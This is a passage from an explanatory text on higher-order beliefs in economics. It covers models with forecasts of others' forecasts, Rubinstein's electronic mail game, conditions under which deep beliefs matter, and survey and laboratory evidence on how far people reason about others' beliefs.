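w(t) = 0.5·ε(t) + 0.75·ε(t−1) − 0.375·ε(t−2) + …

The observer sees as news a mixture of old shocks that other people may already know about. Kasa and colleagues model a market in which two types of trader each see a different part of what drives an asset's earnings. In that market, these mixtures contain each type's forecast of the other's forecast.

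Kasa used the method to obtain an exact formula for Townsend's model, with finitely many variables. Chahrour and Jurado find that this formula is wrong, because its derivation assumes that every price a firm sees adds independent information, whereas some prices are redundant in equilibrium. Their own proof that the list never ends and their method for computing the equilibrium also use functions of this kind.

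### When a few variables are enough

Huo and Takayama (2024), in *Rational Expectations Models with Higher-Order Beliefs*, ask when, in general, the list can be short. They use Morris and Shin's rule but let the state change over time, with θ(t) = ρ·θ(t−1) plus a shock. Each player gets a new private reading of θ every period, with noise variance σ², and players never see each other's actions.

Each expectation in the hierarchy needs more variables than the one below it, so the whole hierarchy needs infinitely many. But the players' actions depend only on the weighted sum, and that follows a very simple rule:

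ā(t) = ϑ·ā(t−1) + (1 − ϑ/ρ)·θ(t)

where ϑ is a number between 0 and ρ that grows with r and with σ². Two variables are enough, yesterday's average action and today's state. As in the one-period game, the average action equals the average estimate that players would make if their private readings were less precise by the factor 1 − r.

The table shows what happens after θ rises by 1, with ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 1.

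| Periods after the shock | State | Average estimate | Average action, r = 0.5 | Average action, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

After four periods the average estimate is nearly correct, but players with a strong coordination motive have still adjusted their actions far too little, because each doubts that the others have adjusted. Macroeconomists use this mechanism to explain why prices and output respond slowly to events that most people have noticed.

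Huo and Takayama prove that finitely many variables suffice in a wide class of such models, including ones where players look ahead, take several actions at once, or belong to groups with different information. The main condition is that nobody's behaviour affects the information in the signals. The signals may have complicated dynamics, as long as finitely many variables describe those dynamics.

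The result fails once players also see the average action through private noise. Huo and Takayama prove that no finite list then describes the equilibrium. If players use a finite description of how the average behaves to learn from it, their best replies produce an average that does not fit the description. A similar problem arises for the speculators in Bernhardt and colleagues' model, where each best reply needs one more term than the rivals' rules.

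An endless list need not make much practical difference. Chahrour and Jurado replace the noisy price in Townsend's model with an equally noisy reading of θ itself, which makes the list finite. Output and prices respond almost identically in the two versions, and this result changes little with other parameter values. Chahrour and Jurado warn that the comparison covers only one model, and that the shortcut cannot show how a policy change would alter what prices reveal.

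### When deep beliefs decide the outcome

In Morris and Shin's game, the expectations above order k have a combined weight of rᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k rises. With r = 0.5, expectations above the fifth order account for about 3 per cent of the action. With r = 0.9, they account for 59 per cent, and the share doesn't fall below 5 per cent until k reaches 29.

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 shows that it need not. Two players each choose A or B. In the normal state, which is more likely, both gain 1 if both choose A. In the special state, both gain 1 if both choose B. A player who chooses B alone loses 2 in either state, and all other payoffs are 0.

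Only player 1 learns the state. If it is special, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms it. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. Each message has a one in a hundred chance of being lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent. In the special state the computers send a hundred messages on average, so it seems the players should have no trouble choosing B.

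In the normal state, player 1 chooses A. If player 2 receives no message, the state is almost certainly normal, so player 2 also chooses A. If the state is special and player 1 has sent one message but received no confirmation, either the message was lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, and in that case player 2 will choose A. Choosing B therefore yields player 1 at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025, a loss of about 0.51, while choosing A loses nothing, so player 1 chooses A.

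The same argument then applies to player 2 after receiving one message, to player 1 after receiving one confirmation, and so on. A player whose last message went unanswered always thinks it slightly more likely that this message was lost than that the reply was, and knows that the other player would choose A if the message was lost. No number of confirmations is enough to make the players choose B, although both would choose it if the state were common knowledge. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that someone who saw 17 on the screen would still choose A.

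Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz gave a condition in 2007 that separates the two cases. It requires that when a player's beliefs about the others' actions change, the player's best action changes by at most b times as much, where b is less than 1. The effect of all beliefs above order k is then at most a constant times bᵏ. Huo and Takayama note that the coordination game meets this condition whenever r lies strictly between −1 and 1, where a negative r means that players want to differ from the average. Rubinstein's game violates it, because a small change in the probability that the other player will choose B can flip the best choice from A to B. In another 2007 paper, Weinstein and Yildiz showed that without such a condition, if several actions are consistent with common knowledge of rationality, a suitable change in very high-order beliefs can make any one of them the only reasonable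 choice.

Allen and colleagues' asset market is the borderline case, where b is 1, because traders put their full weight on tomorrow's price. Lower-order expectations therefore do not dilute the higher-order ones. With three trading dates left, the first price depends only on the third-order expectation, and the orders stop there only because trading ends. In the example above, an analyst who stopped at the first-order expectation would predict a price of 104 instead of 101.

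### What people seem to believe

The simplest evidence comes from surveys that ask many people to forecast the same variable. Suppose each forecaster has a private noisy signal. When good news arrives, each discounts their own signal because it may be wrong. Averaging cancels the errors in the signals but not the discounting, so the average forecast moves too little, and its revision predicts its later error. An individual's revision should not predict their own error, because a rational forecaster would already have used that information.

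Huo and Takayama compare this with published estimates. For average forecasts, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found in 2015 that upward revisions are followed by outcomes above the forecast, as the theory predicts. For individual forecasts, Bordalo and colleagues found in 2020 that this relationship is weaker, and is negative for about half of the variables they studied, which suggests that individual forecasters often overreact. Private information therefore explains the first finding but not all of the second. The estimates also count against a popular shortcut, which assumes that everyone sees the shocks and wrongly believes that others see them with a bias, because it implies that the coefficient relating forecast errors to revisions is negative and equal for individual and average forecasts.

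Stock prices are less direct evidence. They fluctuate more than simple forecasts of dividends would justify, and returns are partly predictable. Using long-run data on the US stock market, Kasa and colleagues show that rational traders who forecast one another's forecasts could produce many of these patterns. The data don't include traders' beliefs about one another, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.

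In a study published in 2021, Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko, Saten Kumar and Jane Ryngaert asked managers of firms in New Zealand what they expected of the economy and what they thought other managers expected. They then gave randomly chosen groups different information and recorded how both kinds of belief changed. The basic model with private noisy signals did not fit all the answers. Limiting how many levels people reason did not solve the problem, but letting managers differ permanently in their view of the long run did. Chahrour and Jurado expect such data to constrain models that economists could previously adjust almost at will.

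Laboratory experiments, by contrast, find such limits. In Rosemarie Nagel's guessing game of 1995, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0. First guesses averaged about 37, and many were near 33 or 22, which result from multiplying 50 by two-thirds once or twice. In 2015, Terri Kneeland designed a set of games to measure how far people trust the reasoning of others. She classified 93 per cent of her subjects as rational, 71 per cent as also believing that others are rational, and only 22 per cent as reasoning two levels beyond that.

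Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann tested two-player versions of Morris and Shin's game in experiments published in 2014. Their subjects gave the public signal more weight than the private one, but less than in equilibrium, partly because they underestimated how much the public signal revealed about the other player's beliefs. Their choices were close to those of people who reason two levels deep.

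With equal precisions and r = 0.5, such a limit makes little difference. A player who ignores the coordination motive puts a weight of 0.5 on the private signal. The best reply to such players is a weight of 0.375, and the best reply to that is 0.344, close to the equilibrium weight of 0.333. The limit matters much more in the example where the weak public signal did harm, raising the average squared error from 1 to 1.33 in equilibrium. If everyone instead makes the best reply to players who ignore the coordination motive, the same signal lowers the error to 0.94.
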